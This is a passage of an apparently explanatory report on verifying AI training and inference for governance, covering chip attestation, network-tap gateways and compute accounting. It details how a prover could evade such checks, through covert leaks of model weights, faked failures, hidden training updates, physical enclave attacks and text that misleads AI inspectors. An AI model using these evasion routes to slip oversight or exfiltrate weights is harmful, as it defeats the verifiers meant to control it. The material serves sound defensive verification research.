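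That shortcut limits what the proof establishes. The proof shows only that the change in weights was correctly multiplied by pseudorandom numbers derived from the commitments, which would work for any change in weights. It does not compare the weights with the patient records, so it does not establish Namazi and colleagues' claim that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the signed data. It also does not rule out that other data shaped the model. Combining the signature with replayed or proven training steps would close this gap, but would take much more computation. The scheme also assumes that the authority is honest.

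*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a case where the data owner and the trainer are opponents. A bank suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. To prove it in the usual way, the bank would have to show the records to an auditor, which may itself break European privacy law.

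In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training. The trainer commits to its own dataset and later proves that it did each training step correctly. It also proves whether each of its records is in the bank's committed set. The auditor learns how many records overlap but sees none of them. In tests on a public dataset of credit card customers, the protocol identified every record that came from the bank and produced no false matches.

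The protocol works only for linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model. With 23 features per customer, proving a training step took about 3 seconds and checking it took about half a second. The overlap check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of dataset size. A million records would add 20 gigabytes and 75 minutes. A billion would add 20 terabytes and 52 days, though splitting the work across many machines would shorten the time.

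The proof is also incomplete, because the trainer commits to its dataset twice, once for the training proof and once for the overlap check, and nothing yet proves that both commitments contain the same data. Sharma calls this the most urgent problem for future work. The trainer also has to cooperate, and the check recognises only exact copies, so a record no longer matches if the trainer has rounded a number or reformatted a date.

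### Web text that nobody signed

Large language models learn mostly from web pages, books and code, and hardly any of this material is signed by its author. A hospital can sign its patient files before handing them over, but nobody can retroactively sign most of the existing web. A developer can therefore commit to a collection of web pages that nobody outside the company can authenticate.

If an independent web archive published a Merkle root for each of its collections, a developer could prove that a text in its training data also appears in the archive. The proof would show that the text existed by a certain date, so the developer did not write it later to satisfy an auditor. It would not show that the text is true or that the developer had permission to use it. The text might not even be independent of the developer, who could have published it on the web before it was archived.

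The archive also would not stop a developer from selecting genuine pages to steer the model. To make the selection checkable, the developer could commit to its filtering program before the archive publishes its next collection. A verifier could then rerun the program on a random sample of pages and check whether the right ones ended up in the dataset.

Publishers that want to know whether a developer used their work could commit to their articles in advance, as the bank does in Sharma's protocol. The need for exact matches is a serious limitation here, because developers usually strip out menus and advertisements, split pages into pieces and remove duplicates. Both sides would have to agree on how to clean the text before computing any hashes.

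Some training data, such as text the developer generates with its own models, has no outside source, so the verifier cannot use an archive or an author's signature to confirm its origin. But the developer can declare the model, prompts and random seeds that produced the data, and the verifier can replay a sample, as it would replay a model's answers to users.

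## Records signed by the chips themselves

Many AI chips and server processors can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software they are running. Liu and Sharma's training log is secure only if the trainer cannot alter the program that signs it, although that program runs on the trainer's own machine. With attestation, the signing key is in the hardware, where ordinary software cannot read it.

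### How a chip attests to its software

Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* and Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe slightly different versions of the process. In outline, it has six steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret key, and a registry stores the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in component, the root of trust, checks the firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). With secure boot, the chip refuses to run system software that lacks an approved signature.
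3. The chip hashes each piece of software before it runs and adds the hash to a running value.
4. The verifier sends a random number, so the prover cannot reuse an old report.
5. The chip signs the running value together with the random number.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the registry and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

The running value, called the measurement, is a chain like the one in the training record:

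mᵢ = H( mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(softwareᵢ) )

Changing any piece of software changes the final measurement. But the measurement only identifies the software, so the verifier still has to read the approved program and decide whether it does what the prover says.

Confidential computing adds secrecy: the processor encrypts the memory a program uses so that the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The protected area is called an enclave. For AI work, the enclave usually contains a whole virtual machine on the main processor, and the AI chip joins it after supplying its own attestation.

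### Linking a committed model to a device

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype that puts hashes of the model and its data into the signed report. It runs on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia H100. In simplified form, the report for one answer is

report = Sign( m ‖ task ‖ r ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(answer) ),

where m is the measurement and r is the verifier's random number. The verifier compares the hash of the weights with the one the developer published. If they match, and the hardware is sound, the committed model produced this answer inside an enclave. If the developer published a Merkle root or mixed a random string into the hash, the program in the enclave has to compute that value as well.

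A report on training contains the hashes of the dataset, the settings, the architecture and the finished weights. A verifier can link reports, because the hash of the finished weights in a fine-tuning report should match the hash of the weights in a later report on an answer. An invented log would fail verification because no enclave would have signed a report for computations that never took place.

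Large datasets do not fit into protected memory, and the machine's owner could change a file on disk after the program has hashed it. The prototype therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and multiplies the results:

D = h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(dₙ ‖ n)

The product is the same in any order, so training can read the records in random order. A swap can be detected from the number attached to each record. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations, but much more for some dataset operations. Computing a statistic over a collection of novels took 577 minutes with this method and 332 without it. When the whole collection fit in protected memory, the measurement added only seconds.

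### What current chips offer and what it costs

Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips support confidential computing, and Google and Microsoft rent out machines that can run it. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the other chip designers that have built or announced their own versions.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight Blackwell B200 chips.

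| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one chip, tuned software | under 1% |
| Answering requests on four chips, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight chips, tuned software | about 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Answering requests with untuned software, or with long prompts and short answers | 30–40% |

The arithmetic inside the chips runs as fast as before. The delay comes from encrypting commands to the chips and traffic between them. With protection on, sending one command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step ran 2.4 times slower, but only 4% slower after the researchers bundled the commands into one. Earlier work reviewed in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also identifies data transfer between the main processor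 and the AI chip as an important source of delay on the older H100.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not test whether the protection withstands attack. They measured only one server, but a large training run depends on traffic between thousands of servers.

Even so, attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. By Solberg's figures, a proof takes at least 41 times as much work as the answer, so a provider that used 3% more computation for proofs could prove fewer than one answer in 1,000. Attestation also works with the ordinary floating-point model, so the provider doesn't have to serve an integer version. In the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, producing a report took about a second, but one report could cover the Merkle root of thousands of answers.

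### Certificates and evaluations so far

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, and the start-up Mithril Security developed an early prototype called AICert. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security component on the motherboards of most servers. The module records hashes of the system's software at start-up, and later signs a certificate that links a training run's code and data to the resulting weights.

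AICert worked only for fine-tuning on publicly available data in Microsoft's cloud, and nobody outside the project had audited it. A hash only identifies the data, so it cannot establish that a run introduced no backdoors, meaning hidden triggers for harmful behaviour. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the certificate to rule out backdoors, but later acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned datasets.

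*Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) presents commercial software from the start-up EQTYLab that issues certificates for AI processes on Nvidia and Intel chips. This is the company's own account of its product.

Enclaves can also host evaluations. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the evaluator supplies encrypted test questions, and only a program that both sides have read can decrypt them. The program outputs a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", and the hardware signs it. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted such evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. An evaluator could reuse the questions, because the developer never sees them and cannot tailor a model to them. Luck and colleagues wanted to do this with joint encrypted computation.

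*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger version for treaties. Chips in the developer's data centre would produce signed commitments to their code and data during normal work. The developer would later open selected commitments in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where agreed programs would test the data against the rules. Both sides would inspect the hardware in all the data centres and then monitor it continuously.

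### Missing certificates

The certificates a developer hands over provide no evidence about work it did without them. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips is optional, and the chips issue no certificate for work done with it turned off. To cover subgoal 2A, the chips would have to issue a certificate for every workload, and the verifier would need a way to notice a missing one.

Baker and colleagues suggest using secure boot to force every chip to run system software that does this. The developer would declare whether a job is training or inference and where the weights are in memory, and the software would check the declaration. Each chip could also count its certificates in storage that the owner cannot rewrite. If the counter stands at 4,812 and the verifier has received 4,809 certificates, three are missing. A stricter option is offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops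 unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received the certificates. Offline licensing would also make hidden clusters less useful if it applied to every chip from the factory onwards.

The scheme has unsolved problems. The system software has to recognise which data in memory are the model's weights, and a developer can disguise them. A cluster might also include chips that do not run the required software, so Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a certificate from the chips it works with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between chips, which could help show which ones took part in a run and could limit how many work together. It also discusses chips that report their own location.

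### What the signature rests on

A verifier that accepts an attestation trusts the manufacturer first. In the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, Intel and Nvidia supply the reference values for their own hardware and firmware. The researchers checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but the result assumes that both companies' hardware works as described. Other firms also handle the chips, and Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip before a customer uses it.

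Anyone who obtains the secret key can sign false reports that look genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. Firmware also has weaknesses. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can patch some firmware remotely, but not the part permanently built into the chip.

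Physical control of the server has turned out to matter most. In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let a person with physical access to a server extract secrets from its enclaves. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit how current processors encrypt their memory, so a full fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that TEE.fail could obtain a key used to certify an Intel processor's reports. AMD responded to this class of attack with measures that address only some of the weaknesses.

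*TEE Anchor* points out that servers in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This helps a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, because the company's guards keep attackers out. In AI verification, however, the prover often operates the data centre and employs the guards. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat model, so their guarantee does not cover this case.

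Physical monitoring can close part of the gap. Baker and colleagues require only that tampering with secure boot leave traces, provided that inspectors check random machines for them. Verifiers would already need seals and cameras to keep an inventory valid between visits, and these would also protect the signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise recommends that tampering be detectable rather than impossible, and compares this standard with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

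### Proposals for added verification hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate security processor, called a "guarantee processor", to each AI chip, along with an enclosure that resists tampering. The processor could support claims about how the chip's owner uses it, or enforce rules such as a limit on training operations. It could also encrypt model weights before they leave the device, so that only certain other devices can read them.

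*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes to the chip itself, retrofitted hardware, firmware and ordinary software. Scher and Thiergart find a processor placed next to the AI chip most promising in the near term, because designing one small trusted processor is probably much easier than redesigning every high-performance AI chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to count the operations a chip performs:

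- **Many small security blocks.** Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. They are spread over the chip's surface, and no single barrier protects them all.
- **One guarantee processor in an enclosure.** This is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published what it would cost in speed if all the chip's traffic passed through it.
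- **The performance counters that chips already have.** This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because the manufacturers designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them.

None of these designs exists as a working prototype for this purpose. The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years before enough of the chips are in use. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The total of five and a half to eight years is close to the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for special verification chips. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the AI chips, for example on network cables, might take only several months of focused effort.

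### The dispute over trusted silicon

Baker and colleagues see a great advantage in chip features because the chip handles the code and data directly, while every other technical method relies on inferring from outside what the chip is doing. The chip's signed records could therefore "ultimately leave the smallest margins of error" of all the methods they compare.

Baker and colleagues are much less confident about existing chips. Chip designers have an incentive to favour speed over security, and leading AI chips lacked a dedicated security module when they wrote in 2025. They expect that, without a major effort, on-chip methods will have unfixable design flaws. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees totalled $4.1 million in 2024.

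Naci Cankaya makes the opposing case in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to hold out against their own governments or foreign ones. Changes made during manufacturing can hide a malicious function that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya advises the field to give up on mutually trusted general-purpose processors and AI chips for now.

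Supporters of chip features reply that states could examine the chips. Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer, scan it and compare the result with the published design. Harack and colleagues point out that this destroys the chip. If 1% of chips were altered, the parties would have to destroy 459, worth about $14 million at the price above, to have a 99% chance of including at least one altered chip. That is affordable, but it helps only if the scan reveals the alteration. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommend combining several. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes joint design, redundant designs and oversight of production among its options.

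In Cankaya's alternative, each side checks results on its own simple device and releases a result only if the two devices agree, so the sides don't need a chip they both trust. A fast AI chip can still do the heavy computing for a replay. The simple device gives it the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot just copy that answer. Cankaya and colleagues also use mutual checking in their device for recording network traffic.

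The two positions suit different verifiers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A customer or national regulator that trusts Nvidia and Intel can use attestation today at little cost, particularly when the developer rents its machines and cannot open them. Between rival states, the signature is weak evidence if the prover's government can pressure the manufacturer, since the prover is then vouching for itself. Chip signatures can then only supplement other evidence. Harack and colleagues suggest running them alongside commitments from network hardware, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems that do not share a manufacturer or a key.

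## Recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre

A verifier that does not trust the chips can instead monitor the cables that enter and leave the data centre. The machines inside could compute almost anything in secret, but the results are of little use to anyone outside until they leave the building. Suppose a device that the prover cannot influence hashes every byte that crosses the boundary, and the prover must later show, for random samples, that declared work produced those bytes. The prover then cannot send out the results of undeclared work unnoticed.

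### What a boundary record adds

A provider can omit an undeclared model's answers from its own log, but a record made on the cable includes a hash of each one, because every answer has to cross the boundary. If the verifier picks one of these hashes, the provider must explain it. To hide the model, the provider would have to make a false entry, which random sampling can find. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes traffic recorded this way as a "ground truth" for later checks.

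Stock exchanges already record traffic in a similar way. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Deutsche Börse uses 60 network devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. An exchange can trust its own equipment, but rival states would suspect each other's.

### Inside the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device for a verifier who wants a hash of everything and a prover who wants to be sure that only hashes reach the verifier.

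Customers' requests arrive encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts them. The new device sits just behind the gateway, where it can read the traffic going to the servers. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the prover stores the keys for a later audit.

Data travels in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as a piece of an answer, and a header with addresses and technical values. Some header values are arbitrary, so a prover could use them as a covert channel, a way to pass information out unnoticed. The timing of the packets could serve the same purpose. The device handles the traffic in five steps:

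1. The two sides prepare a supply of random numbers that neither of them controls.
2. The device intercepts each packet and replaces the arbitrary header values with these numbers. It stores the original values so that replies reach the right connection.
3. It holds the packets back briefly and sends them on at fixed times.
4. A processor hashes the payloads in groups of packets.
5. The hashes, and nothing else, go to the verifier over a separate fibre.

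The header values need to be random because an outsider who can predict them may be able to hijack a connection. If one side generated them alone, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and their devices combine them bit by bit:

r = a ⊕ b

The operation ⊕ compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random and neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. The sides generate these numbers in bulk beforehand, so this step does not delay the traffic.

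Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that the light divides between them. A splitter contains no electronics, and inspectors can check it under a microscope. The verifier's hashing processor receives the prover's data unencrypted, so the prover needs to know what the processor sends out. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the processor's hashes, and the prover compares these with hashes it computes from its own record of the traffic.

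The processor might still hide a message in the timing or physical form of the light signal. The hashes therefore pass through a re-timing unit that the prover controls, and another splitter after that unit lets the verifier check whether they came through unchanged. Each side records the hashes' arrival times itself, because the device could also hide information in the last digits of a time stamp.

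### One request from capture to verdict

When a customer asks a model to translate a contract, the request passes through the device to a server, and the translation leaves the same way, usually one token at a time. The device handles the translation as part of a continuous stream of bytes that also contains other customers' answers, file transfers and administrators' logins. It is deliberately designed not to interpret any of this content, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit.

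Both sides store the hashes. The prover also keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. An entry might read "hashes 5,010 to 5,204 contain the answer to request 77". The verifier can use the manifest to challenge particular kinds of work without having to trust it.

Weeks later, the verifier picks hash 5,100. The challenge travels over a one-way link into an isolated room inside the prover's data centre. The prover supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a replay. The room contains three small clusters with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.

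Each cluster checks that the supplied traffic matches the recorded hashes, reassembles the request and the translation, and reruns the declared model. It then applies the agreed rules, such as requiring the model to be on an approved list. If all three clusters reach the same verdict, the room releases it to both sides. The verdict may contain only the challenged hashes if there is no problem, and otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

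The verifier can re-examine old records with better software. A prover that wants to cheat therefore has to guess what software will be able to detect at any time until the agreement lets it delete the recorded traffic.

### How much information can still get out

Because reruns differ slightly even when the prover is honest, a verifier may have to accept small deviations, and a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate on an experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that Karvonen and colleagues also used to test DiFR. The verifier knew the seed and sorted tokens by how well a replay explained them. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, this left less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry hidden information.

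The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so a token can carry at most log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17 bits. Half a percent of that is roughly 0.1 bits. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, the leak could reach

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40,000,000 bits per second,

or 40 Mbit/s. A model of 1 terabyte has 8 × 10¹² bits and would leave the building in 200,000 seconds, about 2.3 days. This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full speed and the prover controls all the answers. Without any replay, the same model could leave in about 20 minutes.

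Faked failures carry far less information. Meta's training of Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, this cluster would have about 96 a day. If each interrupted answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it breaks off can carry at most log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits, so 96 interruptions can carry at most about 1.2 kbit a day.

The device cannot remove all timing information either. If it releases packets in 10-millisecond windows, the number of packets in each window could carry up to 19 bits on a 100 Gbit/s link.

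| Possible way out | Highest rate | Time to carry out 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Small deviations in the answers | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets per time window, on one link | 1.9 kbit/s | about 130 years |
| Faked failures | 1.2 kbit per day | more than 17 million years |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more information than the number of packets could. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that the device fix both the order and the number of packets for each connection, which would leave only the opening and closing of connections as a signal.

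Bit-exact replay would shrink the largest entry, because the verifier would not have to tolerate any deviation. According to the *Summary* (2026) of Cankaya's paper on the subject by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), auditors who know how a provider arranged its hardware and software can reproduce its answers exactly, even on different hardware. Of the settings they need, only the batch size changes while a model serves users, so logging it adds little work.

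The gateway could instead choose the tokens itself. The servers would send it scores for about 50 candidates, and it would add just enough noise to mask rounding differences before picking one. The exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to generate a token. If either method cut the leak rate to a hundredth, leaking the 1-terabyte model would take about 230 days.

These figures assume that the prover stays within the tolerated deviations. It could also send something completely different in a few places and hope that the verifier does not check them. *If you can't trust then verify* offers a rule of thumb for this risk. If n random checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false share is below 3/n, because

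(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 checks the limit is 0.03%, and *If you can't trust then verify* concludes that cheating is then almost impossible to hide.

A small percentage of the traffic can still be a large amount of data. Services that send one token at a time wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the cluster in the example would send about 6.9 petabytes a day. Of that, 0.03% is 2 terabytes, enough for two copies of the model. The verifier would need about 32,000 checks to have a 99% chance of finding a single 1-terabyte transfer in a day's traffic.

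Most of that volume is packaging, which the provider could add outside the boundary. At about four bytes per token, the daily traffic would then fall to 140 terabytes, and about 630 checks would be enough. A limit on outgoing bandwidth also helps by limiting the traffic to be checked. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic already uses such limits to protect its model weights from theft.

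### Counting the bits that declared work cannot explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes measuring the amount of leaked information. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier periodically picks an output at random, and the prover must then show that a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

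Information theory has a standard measure for the remainder:

I = −Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the recomputation gives to the i-th token that left the building. The formula resembles the one for perplexity, but the recomputation can use the seed, so it should predict nearly every token with near certainty. A token with a probability of 0.999 adds 0.0014 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit.

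If an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 have a probability of 0.999 and ten have a probability of 0.5, the negative base-2 logarithms of those probabilities add up to about 11 bits, or 0.011 bits per token. If all the answers from the cluster of 200,000 chips were like this, the leak could reach 4.6 Mbit/s. At that rate, leaking the 1-terabyte model would take 20 days.

A total in bits is more useful to negotiators than a pass rate. They can set a maximum rate at which a model may leak, then use the size of the cluster to work out how many unexplained bits per token to allow. A provider with less predictable software would use up more of the allowance, even if it were honest.

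### Confidential evaluation rooms

A verifier cannot recompute anything without using the prover's weights and its customers' data. The interlock paper offers three ways to keep them confidential:

- The prover's machines recompute inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier's machines recompute inside an enclosure that the prover controls.
- The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof.

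If the prover's machines do the work, its secrets stay on its own hardware, but the verifier must ensure that the machines get no outside help. If the verifier's machines do it, the verifier can rely on the result, but the prover must ensure that nothing but the result leaves the enclosure. A proof doesn't require a shared room, but it takes far more computation.

Arms control has a precedent for such rooms. A system called CIVET uses simple hardware and jointly developed software to analyse radiation measurements of a warhead, and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

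Secrecy has to be much stricter in the room than at the boundary of the cluster, where a slow leak is tolerable because it cannot carry much useful work. In the room, programmable machines that the verifier controls handle model weights and private messages, so even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may need only three racks, though, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Parties that trust the same chip maker can use an enclave instead of a shared room. *Auditor in a box* describes a system in which both sides sign a plan specifying the inputs, the steps of the computation and the permitted outputs, and the hardware then runs it.

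Some audit questions have clear answers, such as whether a model is on the approved list, but others require judgement, such as whether a model's answer helped someone with a prohibited use. The system overview suggests using AI models as inspectors for the questions that require judgement. It refers to a design that limits what an AI auditor could reveal by allowing it to reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Text in the records could mislead an AI inspector, so the parties would have to test how well it resists deliberate manipulation.

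### Telling a fault from cheating

An audit in the room can fail in three ways, and they differ in how strongly they point to the prover:

- **The traffic is missing or does not match its hash.** The prover has failed the challenge, since it was responsible for keeping the traffic.
- **The replay gives a different result.** The prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or something in the equipment may have gone wrong.
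- **The three clusters disagree.** The room releases no verdict, and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

Deterrence depends on how often an investigation ends in a clear finding. According to the overview, a state refrains from cheating if the probability of detection times the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain. If only a share q of detected violations leads to a finding of cheating, the condition becomes

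P · q · C > G,

where P is the probability of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain. Suppose P is 99%, the cost is 100 and the gain is 50. If every detection leads to a finding, the left side is 99 and cheating does not pay. If the cheater can pass off nine out of ten detections as technical faults, the left side falls to 9.9 and cheating pays.

Treating every fault as a violation would be no better, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. The overview cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

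The parties can agree in advance on how many faults are normal. With an average of 96 independent faults a day, an honest operator would have more than 130 on about one day in seven years. A limit of 130 would therefore cause few false alarms, and would cap what an operator could leak by faking faults at about 1.7 kbit a day. The verifier needs a limit as well, since its device could leak one bit about the prover's data by deliberately causing a fault.

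*If you can't trust then verify* proposes that a neutral third party's computer, or a team of people in person, examine the inputs and outputs when a mismatch remains unexplained.

Judging whether a use is prohibited will produce more false alarms than comparing numbers. A reader commenting on the online version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* objected that AI inspectors might flag so many harmless records that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore the flags. The objection is weaker for replays, because both sides can repeat a bit-exact computation as often as they like.

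### No other way out

The gateway is useful only if all communication passes through it. Cables are easy to count, but a prover that owns the building could also try to send data by radio, through the power supply or on a device that someone carries out. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to physical security.

In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya concludes that guards, enclosures, sensors and unannounced inspections could hold side-channel leaks to a few kilobits per second. He estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. Blocking every signal would cost far more, so the design accepts a small leak. At 5 kbit/s, a 1-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak out. These figures come from three weeks of research, not a test.

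The verifier also needs an explanation for traffic through the gateway that is not model output, such as administrator logins, file transfers between servers and temperature readings. Nobody can recompute a temperature reading, but the device hashes it with the other traffic, so an audit can check that the amount of data that cannot be recomputed stays within an agreed limit. How much of a real data centre's traffic is of this kind is an open question.

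Inference is easier to record at a boundary than training. The verifier can draw the boundary around a group of a few hundred chips, and little besides requests and answers has to cross it. In a large training run, such groups constantly exchange results, so the verifier has to enclose the whole cluster or tap the much faster links between the machines.

### Tests so far

As of June 2026, nobody had built the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation that processed about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 2,600 times slower than a single 100 Gbit/s link. They point to an earlier device, built on a programmable network switch, that cleaned packet headers at 100 Gbit/s. But such a switch is a poor choice for use between rival states because someone could reprogram it, and according to the system overview, nobody has yet fixed these functions in hardware. For a first demonstration,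 Cankaya and colleagues suggest one server, one gateway and one verification server, which a small team could build in a few months.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces a larger test of a different design. The company plans to equip two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. A team at the institute will choose its own attacks, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The project is planned to last 18 months.

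The network cards in Lucid's first version commit to traffic measurements such as volume, but the system does not keep a full record of the traffic. It relies on attestation to identify the loaded model. This version will therefore not show whether a gateway like Cankaya's works, although Lucid also intends to build systems for recomputation.

Lucid Computing cites a status report by the engineering firm Amodo Design, which rates the secure installation of taps and the security of replay servers as not on track. Attack tests of recomputation have not started. Lucid also warns that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

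### Hidden work that the boundary record misses

A prover can use declared work for an undeclared purpose. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. A developer could generate the attempts on 95% of its chips, which are under verification, and compute the updates on the other 5% in a hidden data centre. The first attempts could pass a replay, because the declared model produced them. But after each update, the attempts would come from an undeclared model.

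According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, existing verification proposals would create some obstacles for the developer. The developer would have to keep sending updated weights back to the monitored chips, which takes a long time if the agreement limits bandwidth. Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict incoming information, so their device alone would not slow these updates. The developer might also have to send some of the attempts out through the taps, where a replay could show that they do not match the declared model.

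Some secret work has very small results. A hidden experiment may only need to show which of 1,000 training methods works best, and that answer fits into 10 bits. Even the 1.2 kbit a day from faked failures could carry more than 100 such answers. Cankaya and colleagues regard this combination of hidden computing and tiny messages as the main remaining risk, and do not expect anyone to block every bit.

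Other results do not have to leave the building. Employees could read them on a screen inside, or a secret model could write code that automated agents use in the same cluster. The system overview assumes that the verifier monitors who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, but that monitoring does not show what the chips are computing. For that, the verifier has to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done.

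## Accounting for all the computing done in a declared cluster

A declared cluster can do only a limited amount of computing in a month. If a verifier confirms what the chips were doing for most of that time, any secret work has to fit into the rest. Compute accounting rests on this subtraction:

unverified time = available time − verified time

Scher and Thiergart describe the operator's task as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Shavit suggested something similar earlier in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, where a developer shows that it did not carry out a forbidden training run partly by proving which runs it did carry out.

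### How small the remainder has to be

Take the developer with 100,000 chips, and suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. In 30 days the cluster can do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A run of 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, would use 3.9% of the cluster's monthly capacity, so the verifier has to account for more than 96% of the month's computing. If a secret run could be spread over six months, the verifier would have to account for 99.4% of the computing in that period.

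Real programs run well below peak speed. At 40% of the peak, the speed assumed for this cluster earlier, declared jobs could occupy every chip all month and still add up to only 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The other 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations of peak capacity would look unexplained, even though no chip was idle. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem, because a chip that spends a full hour on a verified job cannot do anything else in that hour. But the verifier then has to find out how long each job needs, as well as whether it produced the declared result.

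Cloud companies could do a simpler kind of accounting from their business records. Under the audits in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a provider would calculate for each customer

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips,

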